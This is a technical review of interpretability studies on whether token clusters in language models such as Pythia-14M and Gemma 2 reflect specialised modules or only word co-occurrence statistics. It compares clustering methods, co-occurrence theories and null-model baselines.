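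UMAP can create clusters that do not exist, so Wang and colleagues redrew the map with a wide range of settings and kept only what appeared in all of them. The models trained from all four seeds have a spacing fin at the end of training, although in only two of them does the fin separate from the main body at one stage. The fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense clump, so whatever sets them apart must lie largely in the remaining 1.6% of the variance.

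Wang and colleagues infer that the model has developed some structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them. They don't have a complete account of how it works, and they write that the fin is "not obviously encoded by a small subset of heads". This makes it harder to call the structure a module, because an experimenter has to know what to switch off to test whether it is separable.

A single attention head could also produce the ordering without a dedicated counter. Suppose a space attends equally to every earlier space, with a weight of 1 each before scaling, and everything else in the text has a combined weight of 10. After scaling, n earlier spaces receive n/(n + 10) of the attention, which is 9% for one space, 50% for ten and 91% for a hundred. The head's output moves steadily in one direction as the run gets longer, because the attention weights have to add up to one.

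Induction heads may also help predict some of the tokens in the "spacing" colour. In a long run of spaces, the token that followed the previous space was usually another space, so copying it gives the right prediction. The colours on the map would not show this, because the definition of a repeated pair excludes spaces, line breaks and a few very common words.

The cluster also depends on the tokeniser, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their model often receives a run of spaces as a series of separate tokens. The Pythia tokeniser has dedicated tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so a Pythia model rarely has to predict a long series of separate space tokens. Pythia-14M's clusters include indentations of 4, 8, 16 and 24 spaces, but each is a single token, so telling them apart doesn't require counting earlier tokens.

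### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues applied the same measure to 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 kinds of text. Each vector has 32 entries. The paper describes the components as attention heads, but its vectors for Pythia-410M have 410 entries, while Baker and colleagues count only 384 heads in that model. The vectors therefore seem to cover other parts of the network too, probably including the MLPs.

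Before looking for clusters, Gordon and colleagues put all components on the same scale and subtracted each vector's own average. This removes the direction that all components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances, since the first component accounts for 71% of the variance in this model. They then linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer neighbours. For a set S that contains less than half of the links, the conductance is

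conductance(S) = (strength of links that leave S) / (total strength of links at members of S)

A set with no links to the outside has a conductance of 0, and a random set has a conductance close to 1. To find sets with low conductance, the algorithm picks a starting token at random and ranks others by how often they are visited by a random walk that keeps returning to the start. It then cuts the ranking where the tokens above the cut form the set with the lowest conductance. If that set contains more than 99% of the ranked tokens, the start was in the dense middle of the data, and the algorithm discards the whole region. It also discards sets of fewer than 20 tokens. Then it removes the tokens it has dealt with and starts again.

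The method has an advantage over a map, because nobody has to judge by eye where a cluster ends. It found 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each, which together hold roughly 500,000 of the 780,000 tokens. The number of clusters depends on the settings, though Gordon and colleagues say that reasonable changes make little difference. The same algorithm finds 288 clusters when Gaussian noise replaces the loss-guided disturbances.

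Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the cluster descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them. To check the descriptions, they drew 30 members at random from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the members they could judge fitted the description. The worst fit was in a large cluster of capital letters, where only 15 of the 27 members they could judge matched.

Most of the clusters are narrow. The average entropy of the tokens in a cluster, a measure of how varied they are, was 1.23. This is roughly the entropy of two to four equally common tokens, depending on the unit.

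The 50.8% match rate with sparse-autoencoder features is less reassuring than it might seem. A feature counted as a match if, in at least 80% of up to 30 sampled contexts, its activation at the position of the cluster's token was in the top tenth of its activations within a 60-token window. The model has already received the token at that position, so a feature that merely detects the word "be" will match a cluster that consists of "be".

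In their published list of clusters, Gordon and colleagues name 23 that are fixed phrases, such as "based on", and 20 of these have a matching feature. Of the 18 they name as more abstract, such as variable names and modal verbs, only three have one. The same feature counts as the match for the "D" in a function name, the variable "v" after "Let", "usepackage" in LaTeX documents and a separator in email addresses. The two methods therefore agree mainly where a cluster is little more than a particular token, which doesn't show whether the model has parts for broader categories.

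Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist in larger models. They calculated the conductance of the 510 sets from Pythia-14M among the vectors of five other Pythia models, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The values were well below those of random sets in every model. When they repeated the full search in the larger models, they found fewer clusters, between 241 and 358. They mention several possible causes, including harder sampling and less reliable distances when vectors have more entries.

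This result rules out the clusters being a quirk of one small network. It is much weaker evidence for modules, because all the models learned from the same collection of text, and tokens that share an identity and a setting are likely to cluster in any of them. Gordon and colleagues describe the result as evidence of structure in the data that larger models also respond to.

### How patterns in the text become clusters

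Gordon and colleagues have a theory of why the clusters form. Imagine a table of the true probabilities of the next token, with a column for every context and a row for every token. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens and has a strength. One of their examples has three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop. In its simplest version the probabilities are:

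| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Line break | 0 | 1 | ½ |

This table has two modes. The stronger one (strength 0.71) gives equal weight to the three contexts and equal weight to the two tokens. The weaker one (strength 0.58) contrasts context 1 with context 2, and the capitalised word with the line break. Context 3 has no weight in this contrast because the two tokens are equally likely after it.

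A token in context has a propensity for every combination of a context pattern α and a token pattern β. It is the weight of the context in α times the weight of the token in β. The susceptibility vector is then a sum over all combinations:

χ(xy) = Σ s(α, β; xy) · χ(α, β) − χ̄

Here s is the propensity, χ(α, β) is the model's response to that combination, and χ̄ is a constant. The propensities depend only on the text, and the model enters through the responses. Gordon and colleagues propose that a cluster forms when its members all have a high propensity for one mode and the model responds strongly to that mode. They call such a cluster a sign of internal structure specialised in that mode.

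The equation holds for any model because covariances always add up this way, so the specialised structure does not follow from it. It holds whether each mode has its own head or every head contributes to every mode. A strong response to a mode means that the entries for that mode are large, but they may be large in all 32 components.

Clusters still depend on the model as well as the text. The modes form a complete set of coordinates, so two different tokens in context never agree on all of them. But if they agree on the strongest modes and the model hardly responds to the rest, their vectors will be close. A cluster can therefore show which distinctions the model has failed to learn, as Gordon and colleagues also point out. This is information about the model's sensitivity to patterns rather than the arrangement of its parts.

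In the example with full stops, the capitalised word in context 1 and the line break in context 2 have the same propensities, 0.71 for the stronger mode and 0.87 for the contrast, because two negative weights multiply to a positive one. They differ only in the combinations that mix the context pattern of one mode with the token pattern of the other. Yet in Pythia-14M, capitalised words after full stops and line breaks after full stops are in different clusters, so sharing a strong mode is not enough to form a cluster. The mixed combinations, or modes that the example leaves out, must also matter. Nobody can check this directly for real text, since computing the modes would require the true probability of every token in every context.

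### Function or surroundings

Gordon and colleagues make two arguments that the clusters reflect the computational role of tokens rather than their surface identity. The first is that the same token can fall into different clusters when it has different roles. An opening bracket is in one cluster before a function's argument and in another before a multiple-choice option. The digits "00" are in one cluster as the minutes of a time and in another as part of a hexadecimal number. A dollar sign that begins a formula is in a different cluster from one that ends it.

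In many of these cases, though, the token's function is clear from the token before it. For example, "00" follows a colon in a time and an "x" in a hexadecimal number, so even a table of which token follows which would have separate entries for the two uses. The split shows that the model's responses depend on more than which token it predicts, but dependence on the preceding token would be enough to produce the split.

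Quotation marks give Gordon and colleagues a stronger example. The same straight mark can open or close a quotation, and the two uses fall into separate clusters. Closing marks in prose also lie apart from those in code. The preceding token often doesn't show which use is meant, because a word can come before either an opening or a closing mark. But a skip-trigram can make a closing mark more likely after an opening one, as in the delimiter head of the 3-million-parameter model.

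Gordon and colleagues' second argument is that, conversely, different tokens can share a cluster if they have the same function, as the letters h, u, y, o and w do when they are variables after a multiplication sign. They conclude that the vectors capture abstract categories such as "variable" or "exponent".

The published list splits many categories across several clusters. The variables s and t after a multiplication sign share one cluster, z after a multiplication sign has another, and v after "Let" has a third. At least seven clusters consist of exponents, including one for the digit 3, one for 3 and 4, and one for 4 to 7. All seven contain exponents that follow "**", and none of their descriptions mentions exponents in LaTeX, which uses a different symbol for powers. If the model recognised these categories wherever they occur, we would expect each category to stay together. The clusters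 look more like sets of tokens with similar frequencies after the same symbol.

Some clusters also form sequences. HTML has separate clusters for the opening angle bracket, the tag name, its attributes, the closing angle bracket, the "</" that begins the closing tag, and the name inside that tag. Gordon and colleagues think that such networks of clusters may reflect interacting parts of the model. But HTML's strict grammar allows a different set of tokens at each position, so a good predictor has to treat the positions differently whether or not separate parts handle them.

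### The least rule that could define a cluster

The table below classifies each cluster by the simplest rule that could pick out its members, as a way to gauge how much the cluster requires of a model. The four rules, in order of complexity, are using the preceding token alone, using the preceding token together with something earlier (as in a skip-trigram), copying an earlier token, and counting. Gordon and colleagues did not make this classification, which is based on their descriptions and samples, not on any test of the model.

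| Cluster | Least rule | What the rule uses |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents 4 to 7 | Preceding token | "**" |
| Variables h, u, y, o and w | Preceding token | "*" |
| "States" | Preceding token | "United" |
| Comma between email addresses | Preceding token | "ECT", the end of many Enron addresses |
| Option letter "b" | Pair at a distance | An opening bracket now, option "a" earlier |
| Dollar sign that ends a formula | Pair at a distance | A mathematical symbol now, a dollar sign earlier |
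| "True" or "False" | Pair at a distance | A line break now, a yes-or-no question earlier |
| "he" or "his" | Pair at a distance | A word that a pronoun can follow now, a reference to a man earlier |
| Names in closing HTML tags | Copying | The name in the opening tag |
| Indentation of eight spaces | Copying | The indentation of an earlier line |
| Repeated zeros in lists of numbers | Copying | The token after the previous comma |
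| Line break in fixed-width legal text | Counting | The length of the line so far |

The proportions in the table don't show how common each rule is, because the examples were chosen to cover all four. But they include several that Gordon and colleagues use to argue for abstraction, and very simple rules suffice for these. The rules for the exponents and the variables need only the preceding token.

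The cluster for closing HTML tags is more revealing because it also includes tokens from other kinds of text. It contains tag names such as "a" and "li" after "</", but at least four of the 30 sampled members come from citations in scientific papers, where the letter "b" follows the marker "[@". It is not obvious why a module for HTML would respond to these. Copying would explain the mixture, since in both kinds of text the same marker recurs and the same token often follows it. An induction head that copied the token after the previous "</" or "[@" would get many of these predictions right. The mixture doesn't prove copying, though, because "[@" alone makes "b" likely, so a rule that uses only the preceding token could also explain the citations.

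Copying the last closing tag fails when tags are nested, because the model has to find the right opening tag. A rule for pairs of tokens at a distance can also fail. In a text with many formulas, an earlier dollar sign doesn't show whether a formula is still open. In a list of options, an opening bracket after option "b" should be followed by "c", even though "a" also appears earlier. The descriptions don't show how many cases in the clusters are ones where the simple rule gives the wrong answer. If there are many, the model must be using more than the rule.

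The line breaks in legal text are the hardest cluster to explain with simple attention rules. Some documents in the collection have lines of a fixed maximum length, so the break comes when the next word would not fit. The model can't predict this from the preceding word or by copying an earlier one. It has to track the length of the line so far, and counting tokens gives only a rough estimate because tokens differ in length. Gordon and colleagues note that an earlier method, which groups tokens by the gradients of their loss, also found a cluster of this kind. An attention head might estimate the distance to the last line break in the same way as the head that orders spaces. But if Pythia-14M has a specialised part for any of these twelve clusters, this cluster seems a good place to look for it.

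Even if a rule is sufficient, the model may not use it. Testing this would require text in which the rule and the category don't match, such as powers written with a caret instead of "**", or with a variable name instead of a digit after "**".

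## Category structure that follows from word co-occurrence

Numerals may cluster only because they appear in similar contexts. Several recent papers work out how much of the geometry of language models could come from counts of which words occur near each other.

### From a table of pairs to a cluster

Let P(i, j) be the share of all nearby word pairs in a text that consist of words i and j, and let P(i) be the overall share of word i. If two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with

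M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

which is 0 for unrelated words, positive for words that occur together more often than chance, and always between −2 and 2.

This example uses invented figures for two numerals and two colours from a larger vocabulary. Each word occurs near another copy of itself four times as often as chance (M = 1.2), near the other word in its category three times as often (M = 1), and near words in the other category two-thirds as often (M = −0.4).

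| | three | seven | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three | 1.2 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| seven | 1 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| red | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| blue | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1 | 1.2 |

The rows for "three" and "seven" are nearly the same. An eigenvector of the table is a set of weights, one per word, that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the weights are scaled. The leading eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), which contrasts numerals with colours and has an eigenvalue of 3. The next gives all four words equal weight and has an eigenvalue of 1.4. The last two separate "three" from "seven" and "red" from "blue", and each has an eigenvalue of only 0.2.

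Word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one vector per word from the words around it, approximately finds the leading eigenvectors of this table and multiplies each by the square root of its eigenvalue. With two numbers per word, "three" and "seven" are both at (0.87, 0.59), and "red" and "blue" are both at (−0.87, 0.59). With four, "three" is 0.63 away from "seven" and 1.79 away from "red". The numerals and colors form two clean clusters, although the same calculation produced all the vectors and no part of it is specific to numerals.

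Two words can also cluster without occurring together. Suppose "three" and "seven" now occur near each other only as often as expected by chance, so their shared entry falls from 1 to 0. With one number per word, both still have the value 0.56, and the colours −1.01, because the two numerals occur equally rarely near the colours. With four numbers per word, "three" and "seven" are 1.55 apart, almost as far as "three" is from "red". The two words cluster only when the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce every entry of the table, as is usual in a language model, which has tens of thousands of tokens and hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

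### The shape of a year

Karkada and colleagues use the table M to predict how the members of a category are arranged. They assume that each entry depends only on how far apart its two words lie on some scale, so January and February are related to the same degree as June and July. Shifting every month by one then leaves the table unchanged, so its eigenvectors are waves. The slowest waves are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle a year. They give month m the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), up to a constant, which places the twelve months on a circle.

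Faster waves add ripples to the circle. If the relation between months decays exponentially with the gap between them, the wave with n cycles a year has an amplitude of √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)], where σ is the width of the decay and half a year counts as one unit. The amplitude falls as n rises, so a plot of the two main directions of variation shows only the circle. The theory predicts an open curve for historical years, because they do not wrap around, and something like a map for places.

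Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings they computed from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry. The theory matches the shape and relative sizes of the waves but usually gets the absolute scale wrong.

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a Google transformer with about 2 billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation vector at the last token. The vectors for months formed a circle, and those for years formed a curve. The vectors for US states varied smoothly with location, as they also did in EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model with 308 million parameters. But the strongest pattern among the states in Gemma 2 2B separated two-token names, such as "New York", from one-token names,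 and they left this pattern out of the comparison. Years ending in the same digits also had similar vectors, because the model receives each digit as a separate token. Some of the grouping in a real transformer therefore comes from the tokeniser rather than from how the words are related.

The calculation for months starts by subtracting the average month vector, so it explains how the months are arranged relative to each other but not why they lie apart from other words. The block pattern in the four-word table is the better model for that separation.

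Karkada and colleagues took a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words and set every month–month entry to its chance level, as if months occurred together no more often than unrelated words. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle, in the right order. This is the most useful finding for anyone designing a control. Other words carry the information, since "ski" occurs more with December and "beach" more with August. A table of the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" could not replace the seasonal words.

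The proof follows the same reasoning as the four-word example. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words in the vocabulary, but the deletion always affects the same 144 entries, so it has little effect when the vocabulary is large. This test changed the table behind word embeddings, not the training text of a transformer. It still suggests that if a model trained on text in which no two numerals occur near each other formed a numeral cluster, an experimenter could not rule out co-occurrence as the cause.

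### Categories within categories

Token categories are often nested. Digits are a kind of numeral, and closing quotation marks are a kind of delimiter. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nested clusters from the same table. They take their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links nouns by "is a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird" and "a bird is an animal". On Wikipedia, the average M between two nouns falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of links between them. The fitted curve is 1.97 · exp(−1.235d), so each additional link reduces the average to about 29% of its previous value.

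Nava and Wyart prove that if M depends only on this distance and the tree is regular, the leading eigenvector gives all words the same sign and the later ones split the tree. The strongest split at a high branching point is then always at least as strong as the strongest split at a lower one. In a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those, the fitted curve gives the split between plants and animals an eigenvalue of 2.7, and the splits between flowers and trees and between birds and fish 1.8 each. A clustering algorithm would find the broad categories first and the finer ones inside them, as if the representation had been designed around the hierarchy.

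The test used 15-word trees sampled from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 top-level words, and compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the curve with those of actual vectors. The predictions matched well for both word2vec-style embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. The match was better than with vectors assigned to words at random, and better than with the same 15 vectors shuffled within the tree.

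Middle-layer activations of Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B also beat both shuffles, but the match was much weaker. This matters because most claims about token clusters concern activations. A theory with one vector per word suits unembeddings better than activations because unembeddings do not vary with context, although the only context in this test was the word itself.

Nava and Wyart also re-examined a result that had seemed to require a more specific mechanism. Park and colleagues had found that the vector for a concept such as "bird" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular piece. They connected this with function, since a model could then change which animal it is describing while still describing an animal. Vectors computed only from the fitted curve have nearly the same property, so perpendicular pieces are not evidence of a part that handles hierarchies. Nava and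 Wyart also write that function does not drive the organisation, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that co-occurrence is enough to produce it. A trained model may still benefit from the organisation or reinforce it.

### What the first training steps learn

Word2vec is designed to learn from pairs of words. A transformer receives whole sequences, so the influence of pair statistics on it needs an explanation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) provides one by calculating how the first steps of training change the weights. The model it analyzes has attention layers but no MLPs, and its vectors have one entry for every word in the vocabulary. Each layer has a single head, with attention weights that determine which positions it attends to and value weights that determine what it copies.

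They express the early weights through three statistics of the training text.

- The bigram statistic B records how often one token directly follows another, compared with an even spread over the vocabulary.
- The interchangeability statistic BᵀB records how far two tokens share the tokens that come before them.
- The context statistic Φ records how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text when another comes next.

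Interchangeability is the statistic that most resembles a category detector. Suppose "was" precedes 50% of the occurrences of "happy" and 40% of those of "sad", while "very" precedes 20% and 30%, respectively. If the two words share no other preceding words, their overlap is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26. The statistic multiplies this overlap by the frequencies of both words. "Ball", which mostly follows "the" or "red", has no overlap with either. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words most interchangeable with "they" include "she", "he" and "it", and those most interchangeable with "wanted" include "saw", "had" and "went". Counting preceding words thus groups pronouns together and past-tense verbs together. The context statistic instead links words by topic, such as "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat".

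After s training steps with a small learning rate η, starting from weights near zero, the main terms are

output weights ≈ sη · B
value weights ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ
attention weights ≈ c(s)η⁴ · Q

where Q is a further combination of the same statistics and c(s) is zero until the third step. The order has a simple cause. While all weights are zero, the model predicts every token with equal probability, and the only weights that training can improve are the output weights, which pick up bigrams. Once these are in place, changing the value weights affects the predictions, and once the value weights are in place, so does changing where the heads attend.

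The formulas are the same for every layer, so words become associated by kind and by topic while the layers are still nearly identical and none could have specialised. Specialised parts may develop later, but these associations do not depend on them.

Im and colleagues compared the formulas with a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, the similarity fell as the model learned more, but it was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35.

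An appendix to *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* reports the model's loss after the predicted term was removed from one weight matrix at a time. Removing the bigram term from the output weights raised the loss from 5.35 to 8.29, which is worse than guessing. Removing the value term from a single layer raised it to between 6.19 and 6.53, but removing the attention term never raised it above 5.36. At this stage the model relies on what its heads copy and hardly at all on which tokens they attend to, so it comes close to averaging the words in the context.

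Pythia-1.4B also has MLPs and many heads per layer, so Im and colleagues could not read the statistics directly from its weights. Instead, they ran each token by itself through the model and compared the pattern of similarities among the resulting vectors with the pattern in the formulas. The two patterns agreed strongly early in training but had begun to diverge by step 512, the last step shown. The heads in layer 13 of 24 were the first to differ much from one another.

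Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) study the same period with a different method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*. In Pythia models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, they replaced each head's attention with its average for each pair of tokens over a large body of text. Early in training, this had almost no effect on performance, but it began to reduce performance at about the time induction appeared. So before that point, the average effects of word pairs account for most of what these models do with context.

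Even for averages, neighbour counts only imperfectly approximate attention in a fully trained model. Adler and colleagues tried to predict the average vector of each common token at every layer of GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3-14B. Predictions based on co-occurrence within five words were worse than those based on measured average attention, but better than those based on the other simple substitutes they tried.

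### Clusters among contexts that share no next word

In the co-occurrence explanation, two contexts get similar vectors because similar words follow them. This is incomplete for whole contexts, because a context of a few hundred words is almost always unique and has exactly one next word in the training text. According to a theory called neural collapse, a network trained for long enough on such data, with all answers equally common, should end up with the answers equally far apart, so "red circle" would be no closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

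*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input consists of an arbitrary ID number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant of a shape such as "small circle". The answer is a single token for the combination of colour and shape, here "red circle". Two colours and four shapes make eight possible answers, and each of the 800 inputs has only one. The answer tokens do not indicate that "red circle" and "red square" are related.

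Small transformers grouped the inputs by colour and shape anyway. After 30 passes through the data, inputs with different answers lay closer together if they shared a colour or a shape, and in some models the similarities among inputs correlated almost perfectly with the number of shared attributes. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards the equal spacing that neural collapse predicts. Larger models showed stronger grouping early and more equal spacing later, so the early groups did not result from the vectors having too few dimensions.

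Shared next words are therefore not necessary for contexts to cluster by meaning. But this language still contains pair statistics in a broader sense. "Dark red" and "light red" both come before the same four answers, so a table of which input tokens precede which answers has nearly identical rows for them. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of the clusters with a model that has no attention. It adds up the vectors of the input tokens, scales the sum to a fixed length and predicts the answer. Such a model cannot contain a module for colours or an induction head.

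Their third language is harder to reduce to pairs. Its strings contain brackets that mark a tree. The category of the answer depends on the nearest token in a certain position above it in the tree, and the categories of all the other tokens are random. Two strings with the same tokens but different brackets can have answers in different categories, so adding up token vectors would not be enough. The transformers still grouped the strings by the relevant category, and the groups were faintly visible even after 10,000 passes, most clearly in models whose vectors had only 8 or 16 dimensions. This category structure goes beyond pair statistics. Zhao and colleagues measured the geometry but not the components that produce it, so the grouping could come from a specialised part or from general-purpose heads that follow brackets.

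It is uncertain how far the later collapse carries over to language models. These transformers trained on tiny datasets for thousands of passes, whereas language models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with fresh data. A small language model may never leave the phase in which related contexts lie together. Either way, the clusters at one checkpoint partly depend on how long the model has trained, so it makes sense to compare models at similar stages of training.

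### What a co-occurrence baseline can rule out

A baseline of this kind is simple to build. The experimenter uses the model's tokeniser to count pairs of nearby tokens in its training text, then turns the counts into vectors with as many dimensions as the model's. The same clustering algorithm is run on both sets of vectors. If the numeral cluster appears in both, the model's cluster is not evidence of anything more elaborate than pair statistics, but if it appears only in the model's vectors, pair statistics alone don't explain it.

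Comparing clusters with a co-occurrence baseline is a stricter test than comparing them with shuffled ones. Nava and Wyart's word2vec-style vectors come directly from pair counts, and they outperform both kinds of shuffled baseline. A study that reports only that its clusters are tighter than shuffled ones has therefore ruled out chance as an explanation, but not co-occurrence.

The baseline also has to match the kind of representation. A word embedding has one vector for "May", whether it is a month or a verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave "May" out when they calculated the main directions for months. In Gemma 2 2B, context determines the meaning, and the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer. A table with one row per token is a reasonable baseline for embeddings, unembeddings and class means. It is bound to fail as a baseline for individual activations or susceptibility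 vectors, because it can't separate an opening quotation mark from a closing one when both are the same token. A fairer baseline for single occurrences would add up the vectors of the preceding tokens, as the model without attention does.

Induction and skip-trigrams could also produce clusters that this baseline lacks, so such clusters need not come from modules. The baseline averages over the whole text, so it doesn't record the repetition within a document that induction relies on. It tabulates only pairs of tokens, so it can miss the three-token rules of skip-trigrams.

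Even a perfect match doesn't show whether a network has separate parts for numerals and colours. A network with those parts and a network that looks up all four example words in a single shared matrix can both give "three" and "seven" the vector (0.87, 0.59).

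## How much clustering survives comparison with chance and averages

K-means, a clustering algorithm, divides any set of vectors into as many groups as the user asks for, even if the vectors have no natural groups. So to judge a cluster, we need to know how clear it would look without the structure that supposedly explains it. A null model provides this comparison by keeping some properties of the data or the network and removing others.

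| Null model | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The vectors and the sizes of the groups | Any link between a vector and its group |
| Gaussian cloud with matched covariance | The average of the vectors and their spread in every direction | Gaps, clumps and all other departures from a smooth cloud |
| Untrained network | The architecture, the tokeniser and the input text | Everything the network learned |
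| Averaged attention | The trained weights, the tokens present, and the average attention between each pair of tokens | The effect of word order on attention, and whatever is particular to one context |

Comparisons with shuffled labels, Gaussian clouds or untrained networks can't rule out word co-occurrence as the source of the clusters. Averaging attention is a more specific test, because it removes induction but leaves much of what skip-trigrams can do.

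### The share of variation that groups account for

The 14 models in which Abrahao split up the variation of activation vectors belong to the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The vectors came from one layer before the last, on text from Wikipedia, and the main analysis covered the roughly 500 to 560 next tokens that occurred at least 50 times. The ten groups, which k-means formed from the class means, matched parts of speech only loosely. The total variation is an exact sum:

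total = Σ n(c)·σ²(c) + Σ n(c)·‖μ(c) − m(k)‖² + Σ N(k)·‖m(k) − μ‖²

Here n(c) is the number of vectors for token c, and μ(c) and σ²(c) are their mean and variance. Token c belongs to group k, which has N(k) vectors with mean m(k), and μ is the mean of all the vectors. The terms measure variation among contexts with the same next token, among tokens in the same group, and between groups.

In 13 of the models, context accounted for 79% to 91% of the variation, the token's identity within its group for 4% to 13%, and the group for 4% to 12%. In GPT-2 XL, the one exception, the shares were 69%, 4% and 28%. Abrahao treats this model as a degenerate case because the centres of its groups lie almost on a single line. The shares changed little when the analysis covered 24,000 to 26,000 tokens, and they showed no consistent trend with model size.

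A small share of the variation can still matter a lot for prediction. Abrahao also split the loss of four models into the loss from predicting the right group and the loss from choosing the right token within it. Predicting the group accounted for 36% to 41% of the loss, far more than the groups' share of the variation. The variance split therefore shows that categories are a minor part of the geometry, not that they are unimportant to the model.

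The positions of tokens within a group seem to reflect patterns in the text. In the same four models, a group's class means tended to lie further apart when the choice between its tokens depended more on context, and this held for all 16 combinations of model and grouping. When the groups were parts of speech, the context-dependence measured in one model also predicted the spread in another (median correlation 0.76). The models have different architectures and tokenisers, so the most likely common cause is the language they learned. This arrangement is therefore not evidence of a specialised part, though one could still produce it.

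### Clear groups in a featureless cloud

A common measure of separation divides the variance inside groups by the squared distance between their centres, so tight, well-separated groups score low. Abrahao found that k-means groups scored 20 to 31 times better than shuffled ones for the common tokens and 703 to 865 times better for the full vocabulary. These ratios are weaker evidence of learned categories than their size suggests, because k-means also beat shuffling by 12 to 25 times and 458 to 769 times in Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, which contain no categories. The advantage on the real data was only 1.1 to 1.75 times the Gaussian one.

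Shuffling is a weak comparison because random groups have almost the same centre. If we divide n vectors into two random halves, the squared distance between the centres averages about 4/n of the total variance, so the score is around n/4. For 500 vectors the score is about 125, whatever the shape of the cloud. K-means chooses groups to reduce the variance inside them, which pushes their centres apart even in a smooth cloud.

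The Gaussian comparison is strict in the other direction. Suppose that 500 vectors in two dimensions form two equal clusters, with centres 6 apart and a variance of 1 in each direction. Together, the clusters have a variance of 10 along the line that joins them and 1 across it. A matched Gaussian has the same elongated shape, although it has no gap in the middle. K-means with two groups would give approximately these results:

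| Cloud | Variance inside groups | Squared distance between centres | Score | Advantage over random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two real clusters | 2 | 36 | 0.056 | 2,250 |
| Matched Gaussian | 4.6 | 25.5 | 0.18 | 690 |
| Round Gaussian, variance 1 each way | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 230 |

The clusters score about 3 times better than the matched Gaussian and nearly 10 times better than the round cloud that would remain if their centres coincided. The matched Gaussian scores well partly because of a stretch that the clusters created, so the factor of 1.1 to 1.75 is a lower bound on the learned structure in the 14 models. Even so, a few strong directions of variation account for most of the apparent separation, and tokens can vary smoothly along such a direction without forming distinct groups.

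The same caution applies to the conductance clusters in Pythia-14M, because Gordon and colleagues compared them with random sets of tokens. Any compact region of a smooth cloud would also score better than a random set, since its members are neighbours.

Ordinary shuffling can also hide the influence of word frequency. In all 14 models, groups with more occurrences had centres closer to the overall mean, with an average correlation of −0.61. When Abrahao swapped tokens only with others of similar frequency, the correlation was still −0.44. About 70% of this correlation came from individual frequent tokens lying near the mean, whatever their group.

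### A cosine that arithmetic fixes in advance

The theory of neural collapse predicts that the centres of K classes are equally far apart. The cosine between any two, measured from their shared average, is then −1/(K−1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. In an earlier version of the same work, Abrahao found an average cosine of about −0.10 and took it as a sign of this arrangement. Abrahao withdraws the claim in the newer version because subtracting the average is enough to produce this number.

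Let v(1) to v(K) be the centres after we subtract their average. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

0 = ‖Σ v(k)‖² = Σ ‖v(k)‖² + Σ v(j)·v(k)

The last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different centres, of which there are K(K−1). If every centre has length r, each product in it is r² times the cosine between the two centres. Then

0 = K·r² + K(K−1)·r² · (mean cosine)

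and the mean cosine is −1/(K−1), however the centres are arranged.

For example, take two centres at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the mean is −1/3. The corners of a regular tetrahedron have the same mean, but every pair has a cosine of −1/3, so only the individual cosines distinguish the two arrangements. When the centres differ in length, the identity fixes their mean dot product, and the mean cosine is only approximately −1/(K−1). Random groups of the same tokens came at least as close to the ideal value of −1/(K−1) as the k-means groups did.

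### Clusters in networks with random weights

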